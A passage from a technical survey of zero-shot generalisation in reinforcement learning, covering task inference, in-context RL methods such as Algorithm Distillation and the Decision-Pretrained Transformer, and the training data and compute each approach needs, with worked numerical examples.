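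Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, let the model collect the rewards itself. They assume that the reward in a state is φ(s) · z_r, where φ(s) is a learned list of features and z_r is unknown. After each step, the agent updates two quantities:

- V = λI + sum of φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ over the states visited so far, where I is the identity matrix and λ a small constant
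- ẑ = V⁻¹ × sum of φ(s) r, the least-squares estimate of z_r

V records how much the agent has seen of each feature. The agent then follows the policy z with the highest value of

ψ(s, z) · ẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

where ψ(s, z) is the total of each feature, with later steps discounted, that policy z is expected to collect from state s. The first term is the policy's estimated return. The second is larger for policies that visit features the agent has seen little of, and β sets its weight.

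Suppose there are two regions, each with its own feature, and λ = β = 1. The agent has spent nine steps in region 1, where it earned a total reward of 3, and none in region 2. Then V has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and ẑ = (0.3, 0). A policy that spends five steps in region 1 scores 1.5 + 5/√10 = 3.1, and one that spends five steps in region 2 scores 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent tries region 2. If it finds no reward there in nine steps, the second score falls to 1.6 and the agent returns to region 1.

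This estimate avoids the corridor problem. It depends only on the states visited and the rewards found there, so it does not matter who chose the actions.

On simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, the method identified the task within a handful of episodes and eventually matched or beat the usual procedure, which used far more labelled data. Rupf and colleagues also prove that total regret over n episodes grows at most in proportion to d√n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model and a reward that the features can represent exactly, and it covers a version that chooses z only once per episode.

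Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, arrived at nearly the same rule and tested it in a 9 × 9 grid with nine features and noisy rewards. Across ten random reward functions, the agent was following the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps. It needed at least as many reward samples as labelling all 81 states in advance, but nobody had to label them. The timing also partly reflects their choice of β, which they kept at 1 for the first 50 steps and lowered to 0 by step 150, after which the agent could only exploit.

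When Bagot and colleagues switched off the reward to study exploration alone, the agent covered its nine features at least as fast as an explorer that visited every state. But it skipped some corners of the grid, because one step anywhere in a region was enough to register that region's feature. They point out that the method cannot proceed if the features do not capture the new reward, or if the model never learned a good policy for it.

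## Explicit task representations or learned memory

An agent has to turn data from a new environment into a form its policy can use. The designer can train a separate encoder to produce a task vector, or let the policy's own training determine what a recurrent network or transformer retains.

### The case for a separate task vector

A developer can inspect a task vector. Ingebrand and colleagues compared the coefficients that their function encoder assigned to simulated Half-Cheetah bodies, changing one hidden parameter at a time. The coefficients moved further apart as the bodies became more different. Torso length had the largest effect, followed by motor strength, so the coefficients showed which properties of the robot most affect its motion. A recurrent memory is harder to interpret because it mixes the task with the robot's current movement and anything else that helped the policy.

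A task vector can also take little computation to update. The function encoder's coefficients are averages over transitions, so a small computer could revise them after every step with fixed memory and no gradients. In the Half-Cheetah experiment, an ordinary network without access to the example transitions did worst, because it could only predict the motion of an average body. The function encoder that learned only the difference from the average body still worked well with 50 transitions instead of 5,000, although it took 75% longer to train than the ordinary network.

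The same experiment is more a test of reading a supplied dataset than of memory, because Ingebrand and colleagues do not address exploration and assume that the data identifying the task already exist.

A third argument is that an encoder can learn from prediction alone, which keeps the noisy signals of reinforcement learning out of the task vector. Benad and colleagues block the gradients of the policy and value losses before they reach the encoder or the hypernetwork. When a hidden switch reverses a robot's controls, the encoder has to detect the switch and the policy has to act on it. They argue that an agent trained only on returns mixes detection and control in one hidden state. Their full method scored 11.5% higher on average than a policy that received the true parameters as an extra input.

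Separation alone does not explain that result, though. The plain predictive encoder did no better on the same tasks than AMAGO-2, which learns its memory from returns. The full method did better by adding a shared hypernetwork, normalisation and random masking of the encoder's inputs.

*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an encoder with no signal from the policy needs another objective, such as reconstructing rewards or transitions. A poorly chosen objective can fill the vector with the wrong information.

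### What a predictive encoder keeps

A prediction loss gives most weight to the hidden quantities that change the next state most, whether or not they affect the best action. Suppose a robot drags a loose cable across the floor from the earlier example. Not knowing whether the floor is icy still adds 0.64 to the average squared error. Not knowing the cable's stiffness adds 4, because the stiffness swings the free end 2 metres to the left or right with equal probability.

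If the task vector can hold only one bit, the encoder reduces the error most by recording the stiffness, which no decision depends on. An encoder trained on the return would record the floor instead. Real task vectors hold more than one bit, but the same problem arises when there are more hidden quantities than the vector can represent accurately.

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) makes this argument specifically for the zero-shot case. An agent that will retrain in the new environment benefits from a full description of the dynamics, because its policy may change. If the weights are frozen, the vector only has to contain information the existing policy can use.

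Their encoder reads 20 transitions and outputs two numbers, and the policy's training error updates both the encoder and the policy. They compared it with an encoder that first learned to predict the next state and then stayed frozen while the policy trained. Both versions used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the table, random actions score 0 and an agent trained only on the standard version of the task scores 1.

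| Task and hidden parameter | Joint, interpolation | Predictive, interpolation | Joint, extrapolation | Predictive, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, time between steps | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum, length | 1.01 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| MountainCar, motor power | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Ant, torso mass | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

Joint training did better on three of the four tasks, but on Cartpole the interpolation scores were almost equal, and on Pendulum neither method beat random actions outside the training range. The exception was MountainCar, where motor power can be negative, which reverses the controls. The joint method got about five times as much return there during training as the predictive one, but did worse on new values. This is consistent with Benad and colleagues' argument for keeping the two kinds of learning apart when controls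 can reverse, although one task is little evidence.

Ndir and colleagues also used a standard prediction algorithm to try to recover the true parameter from each vector. Joint training gave the lower error on every task except Pendulum, which is surprising because its encoder is supposed to discard irrelevant detail. In Ant, the squared error was 1,108 for the joint vector and 1,222 for the predictive one, both worse than the roughly 990 from always guessing the average test mass. Since the algorithm could not recover the mass from either vector, the joint method's higher score in Ant must have another cause.

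*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later compared three ways of training the same encoder: to estimate the true parameters, to predict the next state, or to reduce the policy's loss. It tested the resulting policies on a classic control problem in simulation and on a real robot arm that had to push a box to a target. All three beat a domain-randomised policy without memory in every setting, but which one did best depended on the task.

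### Recurrent policies against explicit inference, 2021 to 2023

Joint training still keeps a separate encoder. Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning had already asked whether the designer needs one at all. Methods such as VariBAD, with its explicit belief, had beaten plain recurrent policies in several papers. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that poor implementations were to blame. They identified several choices that matter:

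- **Separate memories.** When the policy and the value network shared one recurrent network, the agent failed to learn even two simple tasks, probably because the value network's gradients drowned out the policy's.
- **The learning algorithm.** Algorithms that reuse old data generally worked better. Replacing one such algorithm, TD3, with another, SAC, raised the return of a simulated four-legged robot that could not sense its own speed from 311 to 2,124.
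- **Inputs and memory length.** Adding past rewards to the input raised returns by up to 30%. The best length of history varied between tasks, and a longer one was sometimes worse.

With these choices tuned, the recurrent policy matched or beat specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments from earlier papers. It beat VariBAD in three environments, including one where a simulated runner must work out whether to run forwards or backwards. It lost to VariBAD in two others, where a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to find the right direction. Ni and colleagues point out that algorithms that reuse old data tended to do worse on those two even when the agent knew the task.

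The recurrent policy also did well on a problem designed for worst-case training. In a simulated runner with hidden density and friction, it scored higher in the worst 10% of test environments than MRPO, which optimises the worst case directly, even though the recurrent policy was trained on average return. On a hopping robot, it matched EPOpt in interpolation and beat it in extrapolation. Packer and colleagues' poor results with recurrent agents in 2018 were therefore due more to how they trained the agents than to memory itself.

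*Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) questions the comparison with VariBAD because it covered only one method of explicit inference and the recurrent policy had received extra tuning. The paper compares recurrent policies with four explicit methods, including VariBAD with a hypernetwork added. It gives every method the same budget, with five learning rates and three training runs for each.

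A plain recurrent network did badly on the simulated robots. A recurrent hypernetwork, in which the memory outputs the policy's weights, had the highest return overall. It led by a wide margin on two of the four robot tasks and was about level on the other two, though an explicit method finished slightly ahead on one of them, a walker with 65 hidden physical parameters. The recurrent hypernetwork also learned fastest in a grid world that Beck and colleagues had designed to favour explicit inference. The goal is visible there only at the first step of each episode, so a task-inference loss directly rewards remembering it, while an end-to-end agent has to discover that remembering it increases return.

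Part of the improvement arises because a plain recurrent policy receives the current state only through its memory, so one vector has to carry both the robot's posture and the task. Feeding the state directly to the policy as well helped, but the hypernetwork was still better on most tasks. Beck and colleagues also added a task-inference loss to the end-to-end agents in a grid world. This lowered the return every time, and changing the loss weight made little difference.

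### Memories that ignore order

Since then, researchers have also built knowledge about the inference problem into the memory itself. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, start from Bayes' rule. If θ is fixed for the episode and the policy sees only the history, the belief after t steps is

p(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) × p(s₁, r₀ | s₀, a₀, θ) × … × p(s_t, r_{t−1} | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, θ)

The policy's action probabilities cancel because they do not depend on θ. The remaining factors are multiplied together, so their order does not matter. Recurrent networks and the transformers used as policies are nevertheless sensitive to order, so they must learn to ignore it.

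MATE uses a small network E to turn each transition x into a vector, and its memory is the sum E(x₁) + E(x₂) + … + E(x_t). Suppose one transition suggests a friction of 0.2 with variance 0.01, and another suggests 0.5 with variance 0.04. If E outputs the estimate divided by its variance, followed by one divided by the variance, the two vectors are (20, 100) and (12.5, 25). Their sum is (32.5, 125), which gives a combined estimate of 32.5/125 = 0.26 with variance 1/125 = 0.008. PEARL uses the same arithmetic for its explicit belief, but MATE has no inference loss. E is trained only on the return, so it can learn to output whatever quantities help the policy when summed.

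Hwang and colleagues compared MATE with a recurrent network and a transformer, each with one layer. MATE matched them on four simulated-robot tasks and outperformed them on ten Meta-World tasks. It also retained a cue along corridors of up to 600 steps, where the recurrent network's performance declined. The Meta-World tasks were all seen in training, and the comparison did not include a method that infers the task explicitly.

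They also prove that a sum can hold all the information the best policy needs, but only if the memory is large enough. For transitions of 40 numbers and episodes of 200 steps, the theorem requires a memory of 16,001 numbers, while the robot experiments used 256. The proof also assumes that θ is fixed. If a dry floor turns icy halfway through an episode, the latest transitions matter most, and a plain sum does not record which ones those were.

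Some recent work still favours explicit inference. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the hidden state of RL², the original recurrent agent, only weakly separated different kinds of task, and that PEARL's single Gaussian belief mixed them together. The paper's own method learns to identify tasks separately from learning to control a particular robot body, but it too needs enough history before its estimates are accurate. Clearly separated representations are useful for inspection and reuse, but Beck and colleagues' results show that they do not guarantee a higher return.

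### Is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer a posterior sampler?

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) has no explicit belief. According to the posterior-sampling theorem, it should still act as if it had one, provided it fits its training distribution exactly. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained models do so, using two conditions that every posterior sampler must satisfy.

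For example, a two-lever bandit might have two equally likely tasks. In task A, the left lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the right lever with probability 0.2. Task B swaps these probabilities. A posterior sampler pulls the left lever with the probability it currently assigns to task A, which starts at 0.5.

**Invariance to reordering.** If the left lever gives a reward and then fails, the belief rises to 0.8 and returns to 0.5. If it fails and then gives a reward, the belief falls to 0.2 and returns to 0.5. The two histories contain the same evidence, so the sampler must choose left with the same probability after both. The condition also covers histories that contain the same evidence but are not reorderings of each other. When rewards are Gaussian with known noise, only the number of pulls and the total reward of each lever matter, so rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 from one lever must have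 the same effect as two rewards of 0.5.

**The martingale property.** A Bayesian agent's belief about its task is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. Suppose the belief in task A is 0.8 and the agent pulls the left lever. The lever pays with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The belief rises to 0.94 if it pays and falls to 0.5 if it doesn't. The expected belief after the pull is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8, the same as before. If the agent could predict that its belief would rise or fall on average, its current belief would be wrong.

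Testing the martingale property requires a model that can generate its own future rewards, but DPT predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in logs of Thompson sampling, which is posterior sampling for bandits.

The experiments used small four-layer transformers and three kinds of bandit. Two had five levers, one with Gaussian rewards and the other with win-or-lose rewards. The third had ten levers whose average rewards depended on two shared hidden numbers. The invariance tests compared each model's action probabilities on 5,000 histories before and after a change that should make no difference. One change sorted the history from lowest to highest reward. The other, which does not apply to win-or-lose rewards, replaced each lever's rewards with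 their average plus fresh noise that cancels out.

| Model | Invariance tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | Failed all | Not possible |
| DPT′ | Failed all | Failed all |
| GDPT | Failed all | Failed all but two |

Sensitivity to order was not the main cause. Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the history could not affect their outputs. The rebuilt models passed the sorting test by construction, but they still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

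Some of these failures are weaker evidence than they seem because the test histories were unusual. A history of several hundred pulls sorted by reward almost never occurs in training, and the replacement noise had a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the real rewards.

The martingale test of DPT′ has a different problem, because the model predicts the reward of the best lever instead of the reward of an arbitrary pull. Suppose the left lever pays half the time, and the right one pays either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. In half of the futures that a perfect DPT′ generates, the right lever would be best and would pay 90% of the time. Averaged over the futures, the belief that the right lever is the better one would rise from 0.5 to 0.66, so even a perfect model would fail the test. GDPT avoids this problem, which makes its failures the most convincing,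 although each martingale test started from a single history per setting.

The failed tests did not imply poor decisions. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, both when it collected its own data and when it received a prompt. DPT′ came close with a prompt, while the original DPT differed more visibly from Thompson sampling. With 5,000 pairs of histories, a test can detect very small differences in probability, and its p-value does not measure how much those differences reduce reward. Two samplers can also often choose different levers with little effect on returns when the levers have nearly equal value.

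Posterior sampling is also not the standard for good performance. On the example floor it never tests the surface, so a model that departs from it could earn a higher or lower return. But the theorem's bound on regret assumes an exact fit, so the failures mean that the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for these trained models. They also mean that a developer can't safely read an 80% chance of pulling the left lever as an 80% belief that it is the better one. VariBAD and PEARL output an explicit belief, but a neural network produces that too, and Chen and colleagues did not test such encoders.

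## Training data, labels and compute that each approach needs

The table shows what a developer needs before starting worst-case training, task inference or either of the two in-context methods that learn from recorded data. Those two methods are Algorithm Distillation (AD), which imitates the learning histories of other agents, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which predicts the best action from a set of transitions. The task counts are examples from small problems, and harder families need more tasks.

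| Requirement | Worst-case training | Task inference | AD | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator access | Throughout training | Throughout training, or varied recordings | To generate learning histories | To train experts |
| Control over environment settings | Must create hard environments | Must vary the task | Must vary the task | Must vary the task |
| Known task parameters | Only the possible range | Optional, as labels | None | None, if trained agents supply the labels |
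| Number of training tasks | Hundreds per update | 7 to 25 | About 2,000 | 80 |
| Trained expert per task | None | None | A complete learning run | One, to label actions |
| Test-time data | None | A short history or a prompt | Several episodes of its own | A prompt or its own history |
| Cost of each decision | One small network | One small network and an encoder | A transformer pass over several episodes | A transformer pass over all the transitions |

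RL² and AMAGO train by live interaction and have roughly the same requirements as task inference, with no need for experts or known parameters. AMAGO also has to process a long history at every decision.

### Worst-case training

A worst-case policy learns from its failures in the hardest environments, so it normally trains in a simulator that the developer can make harder. EPOpt changes physical parameters such as mass and friction, while RARL only needs to apply forces to the robot's body. The developer must know which values are possible, but the policy never receives them. Training requires no expert. At test time a small network maps the current state to an action, so nearly all the computation happens during training.

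Part of that compute goes to training the adversary. The objective is defined by the worst environment for the current policy, so an exact method would have to solve a new reinforcement-learning problem after every policy update. RARL instead alternates between short rounds of training for the policy and the adversary. If both collect equally large batches, half of the simulated steps train an adversary that the developer later discards. Methods that train on regret need further compute to estimate the best achievable return on every level.

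Methods that train on only the worst fraction α of episodes have no adversary, but they discard the other episodes they simulate. With α = 0.1, EPOpt discards nine in ten. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α, which is 10 here. The variance of an average over n episodes is proportional to 1/n, so a gradient estimate from a tenth of the episodes has ten times the variance.

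*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes a second loss, called "blindness to success". For example, a robot that usually runs may happen to test the floor, find it dry and earn 9. If enough other episodes in the batch ended badly on ice, the filter discards this episode and the robot learns nothing from it.

A developer who controls the simulator can avoid some of the waste by sampling hard environments more often. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* shows that drawing episodes directly from the worst fraction would restore the lost efficiency. In the floor example with α = 0.2, the worst fraction is always the icy floors, so the developer could simulate only those and keep every episode. In larger families of environments, the hardest ones change as the policy improves, so the algorithm has to keep finding them.

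*Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the episodes and limits how much a good one can count. The idea follows from another way of writing CVaR, the average return G over the worst fraction α:

CVaR = max over C of { C − E[max(C − G, 0)] / α }

For a fixed C, the policy that maximises the expression in brackets also maximises the average of min(G, C). The algorithm can therefore train on every episode, as long as it counts any return above C as C. With α = 0.5 and a cap of 9, running scores 5.2 on the example floor, walking 4 and testing first 7.8, so testing first is best, as it is under CVaR itself. With a cap of 4, running scores 1.2, walking 4 and testing first 3.8, so the robot would wrongly choose to walk. The right cap depends on the returns of the best policy, which are unknown in advance.

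### Task inference with and without the true parameters

A task-inference policy learns across all the training tasks at once, so it needs varied tasks but no expert for each. The cartpole model of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris learned from seven combinations of pole mass and length, and the forward-backward models of Bobrin and colleagues stopped improving at about 25 layouts. A task family with more hidden parameters would need more training tasks. At test time, encoders typically take 16 to 100 transitions as input, and each decision takes one pass through the encoder and one through a small policy network.

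If the training simulator reveals θ, every transition is already labelled with it. The encoder can learn by ordinary regression, and the value network can take θ as an input even though the policy cannot; SIRSA depends on both. The developer can also check the encoder directly, for example by measuring how quickly its error falls as the history grows.

For real machines or patients, the environment parameters θ are unknown, so the developer has to know at least which transitions came from the same environment. If the recordings are shuffled across environments, the encoder reads transitions that contain no information about the current environment, and the model predicts no better than one without an encoder.

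The developer must choose what the task encoder predicts, and has no true value to compare the task vector with. A low return could therefore mean that the encoder misidentified the task or that the policy handled it badly. Recorded data can replace the simulator, but only if the data from different tasks overlap enough to tell the tasks apart, a condition set out by Dorfman and colleagues.

### Why Algorithm Distillation needs learning histories

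Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfectly trained AD model does with a history x:

p(a | x) = sum over θ of p(θ | x) × P(a | x, θ)

P(a | x, θ) is the probability that the source algorithm, training on task θ, would choose action a after history x. The transformer infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would have at that point in its training.

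If the logs come only from fully trained experts, every episode goes straight to the goal, and the model has no examples of correcting a wrong guess to imitate. The developer therefore has to run a reinforcement-learning algorithm on every training task and save the full log, including the early, poor episodes. Ma, Zheng and Xiao ran their source algorithm for 100,000 steps on each grid-world task and a million on each robot-arm task.

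AD needs no task parameters, because the logs contain only observations, actions and rewards, but it does need many tasks. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman et al., 2024) estimates that an agent has to see about 2,000 combinations of two hidden locations in a 9 × 9 room before it starts to adapt to new ones.

### Why the Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs good labels

DPT has looser requirements for its input, which can come from a random policy, but every training example needs the best action as its label. If a worse policy supplies the labels, more transitions help the model identify the task but don't improve its actions. For example, if the labelling policy runs on ice half the time, a DPT that has identified the floor as icy with certainty will also run half the time, for an average return of −3.

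Lee and colleagues replaced optimal labels with labels from PPO agents trained for 1,000 episodes on each of 80 goals, and DPT still did better than AD on the same data. Even without optimal labels, the developer has to train an agent for every task, which is the main burden at larger scale. Vintix II, for example, needed a demonstrator for each of its 209 training tasks.

### Learning from suboptimal data

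Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, train on the recorded actions instead of the labels. Their Decision Importance Transformer (DIT) weights each action by exp(A/η), where A is the action's advantage (how much its expected return exceeds the recorded policy's average in that state) and η controls how strongly the weights favour good actions.

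Suppose the recorded policy runs on half the icy floors and walks on the others. Its average return on ice is −3, with an advantage of 7 for walking and −7 for running. With η = 7, the weights are 2.72 for walking and 0.37 for running, so the trained policy walks 88% of the time. This raises the average return on ice from −3 to about 2.3. If the recorded policy had never walked on ice, no choice of weights would help.

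The advantages are hard to estimate because the recordings have no task labels and may include only a few episodes per task. DIT therefore trains two more transformers to estimate values in context, using information shared across tasks. In the room with a hidden goal, DIT began below AD and DPT but overtook both within 40 episodes. On Meta-World reaching tasks with a simulated robot arm, DPT kept a clear lead.

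DIT's training data were better than the word "suboptimal" suggests. For the two navigation problems, Dong and colleagues mixed optimal actions with random ones until the average reward was below 30% of the optimum. For the two robot problems, they sampled from the logs of agents that had trained to convergence on each task. DIT can therefore be trained without knowing which actions are good, but the data must still include good actions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the policies that produced the data must earn reasonable rewards.

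### Learning from random behaviour

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, do without a competent agent. Their method, State-Action Distillation, creates labels for DPT as follows:

1. Put the agent in a randomly chosen state.
2. Try every possible action there, and after each one act at random for a fixed number of steps.
3. Use the action that led to the highest return as the label. If no action reached the goal, discard the state and pick another.

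In a 7 × 7 room with five actions, labelling a state with seven-step runs takes at most 35 simulated steps, far fewer than training an expert requires. Runs of seven steps worked best. Longer runs made the labels less accurate, and shorter ones produced labels only for states close to the goal.

The labels are correct only if the action that is best when followed by random actions is also best when followed by skilled ones. This holds when there is a single goal and no other reward, because a random walker also tends to arrive sooner when it starts closer. It can fail in other tasks. For example, if the shortest route runs along a ledge, a random walker usually falls off, so the labels will favour a long detour that a skilled agent would not need. Chen and Paternain limit their claims to bandits and single-goal navigation.

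On average over five such problems, the method came within 18.6% of DPT with optimal labels when both were prompted with random data, and within 12.3% when they collected their own. On the one problem with camera images, it reached only about half of DPT's performance. It handles only discrete actions and needs a simulator that can start from any state, so the developer relies less on experts but needs more control over the environment.

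### Learning from preferences

The methods so far need a numerical reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* replaces it with comparisons during both training and deployment. A judge picks the better of two actions at each step, or the better of two whole trajectories. The simplest variant gives DPT comparisons instead of rewards as input, but still needs a target action for every training example. Two other variants train on the comparisons alone. In bandit, navigation and robot-control tasks, the approach performed about as well as methods with full access to rewards.

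In such experiments, a program simulates the judge from a hidden reward function, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first option preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first option's score minus the second's

Under this model, a judge who compares a running robot with a walking one on a dry floor prefers running 99.8% of the time, since d = 10 − 4 = 6. People may be less consistent. Comparing single actions is also difficult, because the judge must know which action is better in the long run, and that is much of what an expert would supply. Comparing trajectories requires less knowledge but gives only one bit of information per pair of episodes.

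### XLand-100B: what the data cost at scale

Nikulin and colleagues built XLand-100B to test in-context methods on thousands of grid-world tasks. Each task has a goal and up to nine hidden rules, such as one that turns two adjacent objects into a third. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 area around itself. The dataset contains learning histories for 28,876 tasks, with 2.5 billion episodes and 113 billion transitions, and took 50,000 GPU-hours to collect.

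Even with this fast simulator, an ordinary PPO agent earned no reward on the hardest tasks, so Nikulin and colleagues first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks for 25 billion steps, with the rules visible. They then hid the rules and trained it further on each task separately, for about a billion steps in 8,192 parallel copies of the environment. They recorded 32 of the copies, so the dataset keeps about 0.4% of that experience. For DPT, they used the final agent for each task to label every step in its log with the action it would have taken. These labels increasingly matched the recorded actions towards the end of training, which suggests that the labelling worked.

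On the simpler of the two datasets, AD improved only from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes on unseen tasks, while the source agents had finished at 0.92 on average. On the main dataset it reached a similar level faster. It struggled with tasks that had many rules, even ones from its training set. DPT showed no in-context learning even on the simplest tasks. Nikulin and colleagues attribute this to partial observability. Two places can look alike in a 5 × 5 view but require different actions, and DPT chooses its action from the current view and an unordered set of transitions. More data and compute did not make up for this mismatch.

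### The cost of long histories

AD's long inputs take a lot of compute because attention compares every token with every other. For Meta-World, Ma, Zheng and Xiao gave AD a window of 400 transitions, or four episodes. With one token each for the observation, action and reward, the window holds 1,200 tokens, and choosing each action takes 1.84 billion arithmetic operations. Their source policies have two hidden layers of 64 units. A network of that size with 11 inputs and 4 outputs would take only about 10,000 operations per action.

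Their method, Recurrent Algorithm Distillation (RAD), adds a second transformer that compresses old experience. On Meta-World it works like this:

1. The agent collects 80 transitions in its working memory.
2. The second transformer summarises them in 60 learned tokens, and the agent keeps only the last 20 transitions in full.
3. When the working memory fills up again, the second transformer reads the old summary and the new transitions and proposes a replacement. A learned gate decides, number by number, how much of the old summary to keep.

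The window therefore never exceeds 300 tokens, however long the agent acts.

| Problem | Window, AD (tokens) | Window, RAD (tokens) | Operations per action, AD (millions) | Operations per action, RAD (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with interruption | 900 | 165 | 263 | 43 |
| Room with a hidden goal | 240 | 90 | 145 | 28 |
| Room with a hidden key and door | 300 | 216 | 203 | 86 |
| Meta-World | 1,200 | 300 | 1,840 | 131 |

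On Meta-World, a window a quarter as long reduced the number of operations by a factor of 14. Some of the work grows in proportion to the window's length and some with its square, so the reduction lies between factors of 4 and 16. The counts are roughly those for a model that reprocesses the whole window for every action. Caching earlier intermediate results, as language-model servers do, would reduce the computation for both methods, at least until the window is full.

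The bandit problem tests whether the summary keeps the information the agent needs. The agent pulls levers 50 times, goes through a run of meaningless steps without reward, and then pulls 50 more times. AD with a window of 50 transitions lost the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. The interruption lasted 50 steps in training. With interruptions of 100 and 200 steps, RAD still matched UCB, the algorithm it imitates, while AD with the long window did much worse. RAD also outperformed AD in both rooms and generally matched or beat it on Meta-World.

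RAD is harder to train than AD. On the bandit problem, RAD needed about 60,000 updates to converge, plus separate training for the compressor, while AD with the long window had overtaken AD with the short window by 30,000 updates. RAD's gradients must also pass back through many rounds of compression, which makes training less stable. RAD needs the same complete learning histories as AD.

### Can one training task be enough?

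A developer who knows the equations of motion can sometimes replace additional training tasks with calculus. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train in a single environment θ₀ and estimate what would have happened in nearby ones. Let f give the next state and R the reward. For a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) and a small change Δ in the task parameter, they compute

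- new next state = s′ + (∂f/∂θ) Δ
- new reward = r + (∂R/∂θ) Δ + (∂R/∂s′)(∂f/∂θ) Δ

The last term accounts for the change in reward caused by the shift in the next state. The agent trains on these altered transitions with any algorithm that can reuse old data. In effect, it solves the context-enhanced Bellman equation, which replaces the true transitions and rewards with a linear approximation around θ₀.

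Suppose a push changes a cart's speed by 1/m, and the training cart has mass m = 1. The derivative there is −1, so the linear estimate for m = 1.1 is 0.9, against a true value of 0.909. For m = 1.2 it is 0.8, against 0.833. Doubling the distance from the training mass almost quadruples the error. Chapman and colleagues proved that the error in the value function also grows with the square of the distance from θ₀, and confirmed this in a small grid world that they could solve exactly. Their theorem limits the discount factor γ. For instance, if the policy's actions change as fast as the state does, γ must be below about one half, while practitioners often use 0.99.

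The baselines were training on θ₀ alone and domain randomisation over real neighbouring environments. On a pendulum with a variable goal, the method and domain randomisation both beat training on θ₀ alone. The method did much better than domain randomisation for some goals, although it used only one real environment. On two simulated robots, it performed about as well as domain randomisation, but the agent trained on θ₀ alone did best at the fastest target speeds.

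The method needs fewer tasks, but it requires the developer to have the derivatives of the transitions and rewards, and this form of it also needs deterministic transitions. The policy receives θ as an input, so a robot with an unknown payload would still have to identify the payload's mass.

### How many tasks cover a range

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, ask how many training tasks a developer needs to cover a whole range of θ. They train controllers on separate source tasks, then use each one unchanged on other tasks. The loss in moving from task θ to task θ̃ is

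D(θ; θ̃) = max over controllers π trained on θ of [ J(θ, π) − J(θ̃, π) ]

where J is the return. A source task covers every task on which this loss is at most a tolerance ε, and the task-space complexity is the smallest number of source tasks that together cover the range.

The loss depends on the direction of transfer. In the running example, a controller trained on ice walks, which earns 4 on both floors, so its loss on a dry floor is 0. A controller trained on a dry floor runs, and its loss on ice is 20. Training on ice alone is therefore enough for both floors, although walking on a dry floor earns 6 less than running. A small loss does not mean that a controller does well, because the measure compares the controller with its own performance on its source task.

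If θ ranges from 0 to 1 and the return falls by 10 for each unit of distance from the source, a tolerance of 1 lets each source cover an interval of length 0.2, so five sources are enough. Halving the tolerance doubles the number to ten. Cho and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the number grows as (1/ε)^d for d parameters and tolerance ε, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 4 for two parameters and by 64 for six.

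They tested this on a spring with variable stiffness and damping, and on cartpole with variable pole length and cart mass. The table shows how many controllers each selection method needed to cover all the tasks on a grid.

| Selection method | Spring (10,000 tasks) | Cartpole (400 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, estimated coverage | 296 | 290 |
| Greedy choice, estimated coverage | 139 | 229 |
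| Greedy choice, every controller tested on every task | 4 | 31 |

The first two rows assume that each controller covers only a circle around its source task, with a radius based on how fast its return can fall. Real coverage extends much further in some directions. On cartpole, for example, a controller tolerated large changes in the cart's mass but not in the pole's length. The estimates are therefore too high, by a factor of about 35 for the spring and 7 for cartpole.

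These figures count only the controllers to deploy. More must be trained, because the selection method needs candidates to choose from. Cho and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of the 400 cartpole tasks for a million steps each, or two billion steps in total. Picking the right controller at test time also requires knowing θ. A single policy trained on all the selected tasks would not need θ, but might need a different number of tasks.

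## What happens outside the training range

A worst-case policy depends on the new environment being inside its uncertainty set. Task inference and in-context transformers depend on the new task resembling the training tasks closely enough for the history to identify it. Either assumption can fail, and how badly a policy then performs depends largely on how it was trained.

### A floor that training did not include

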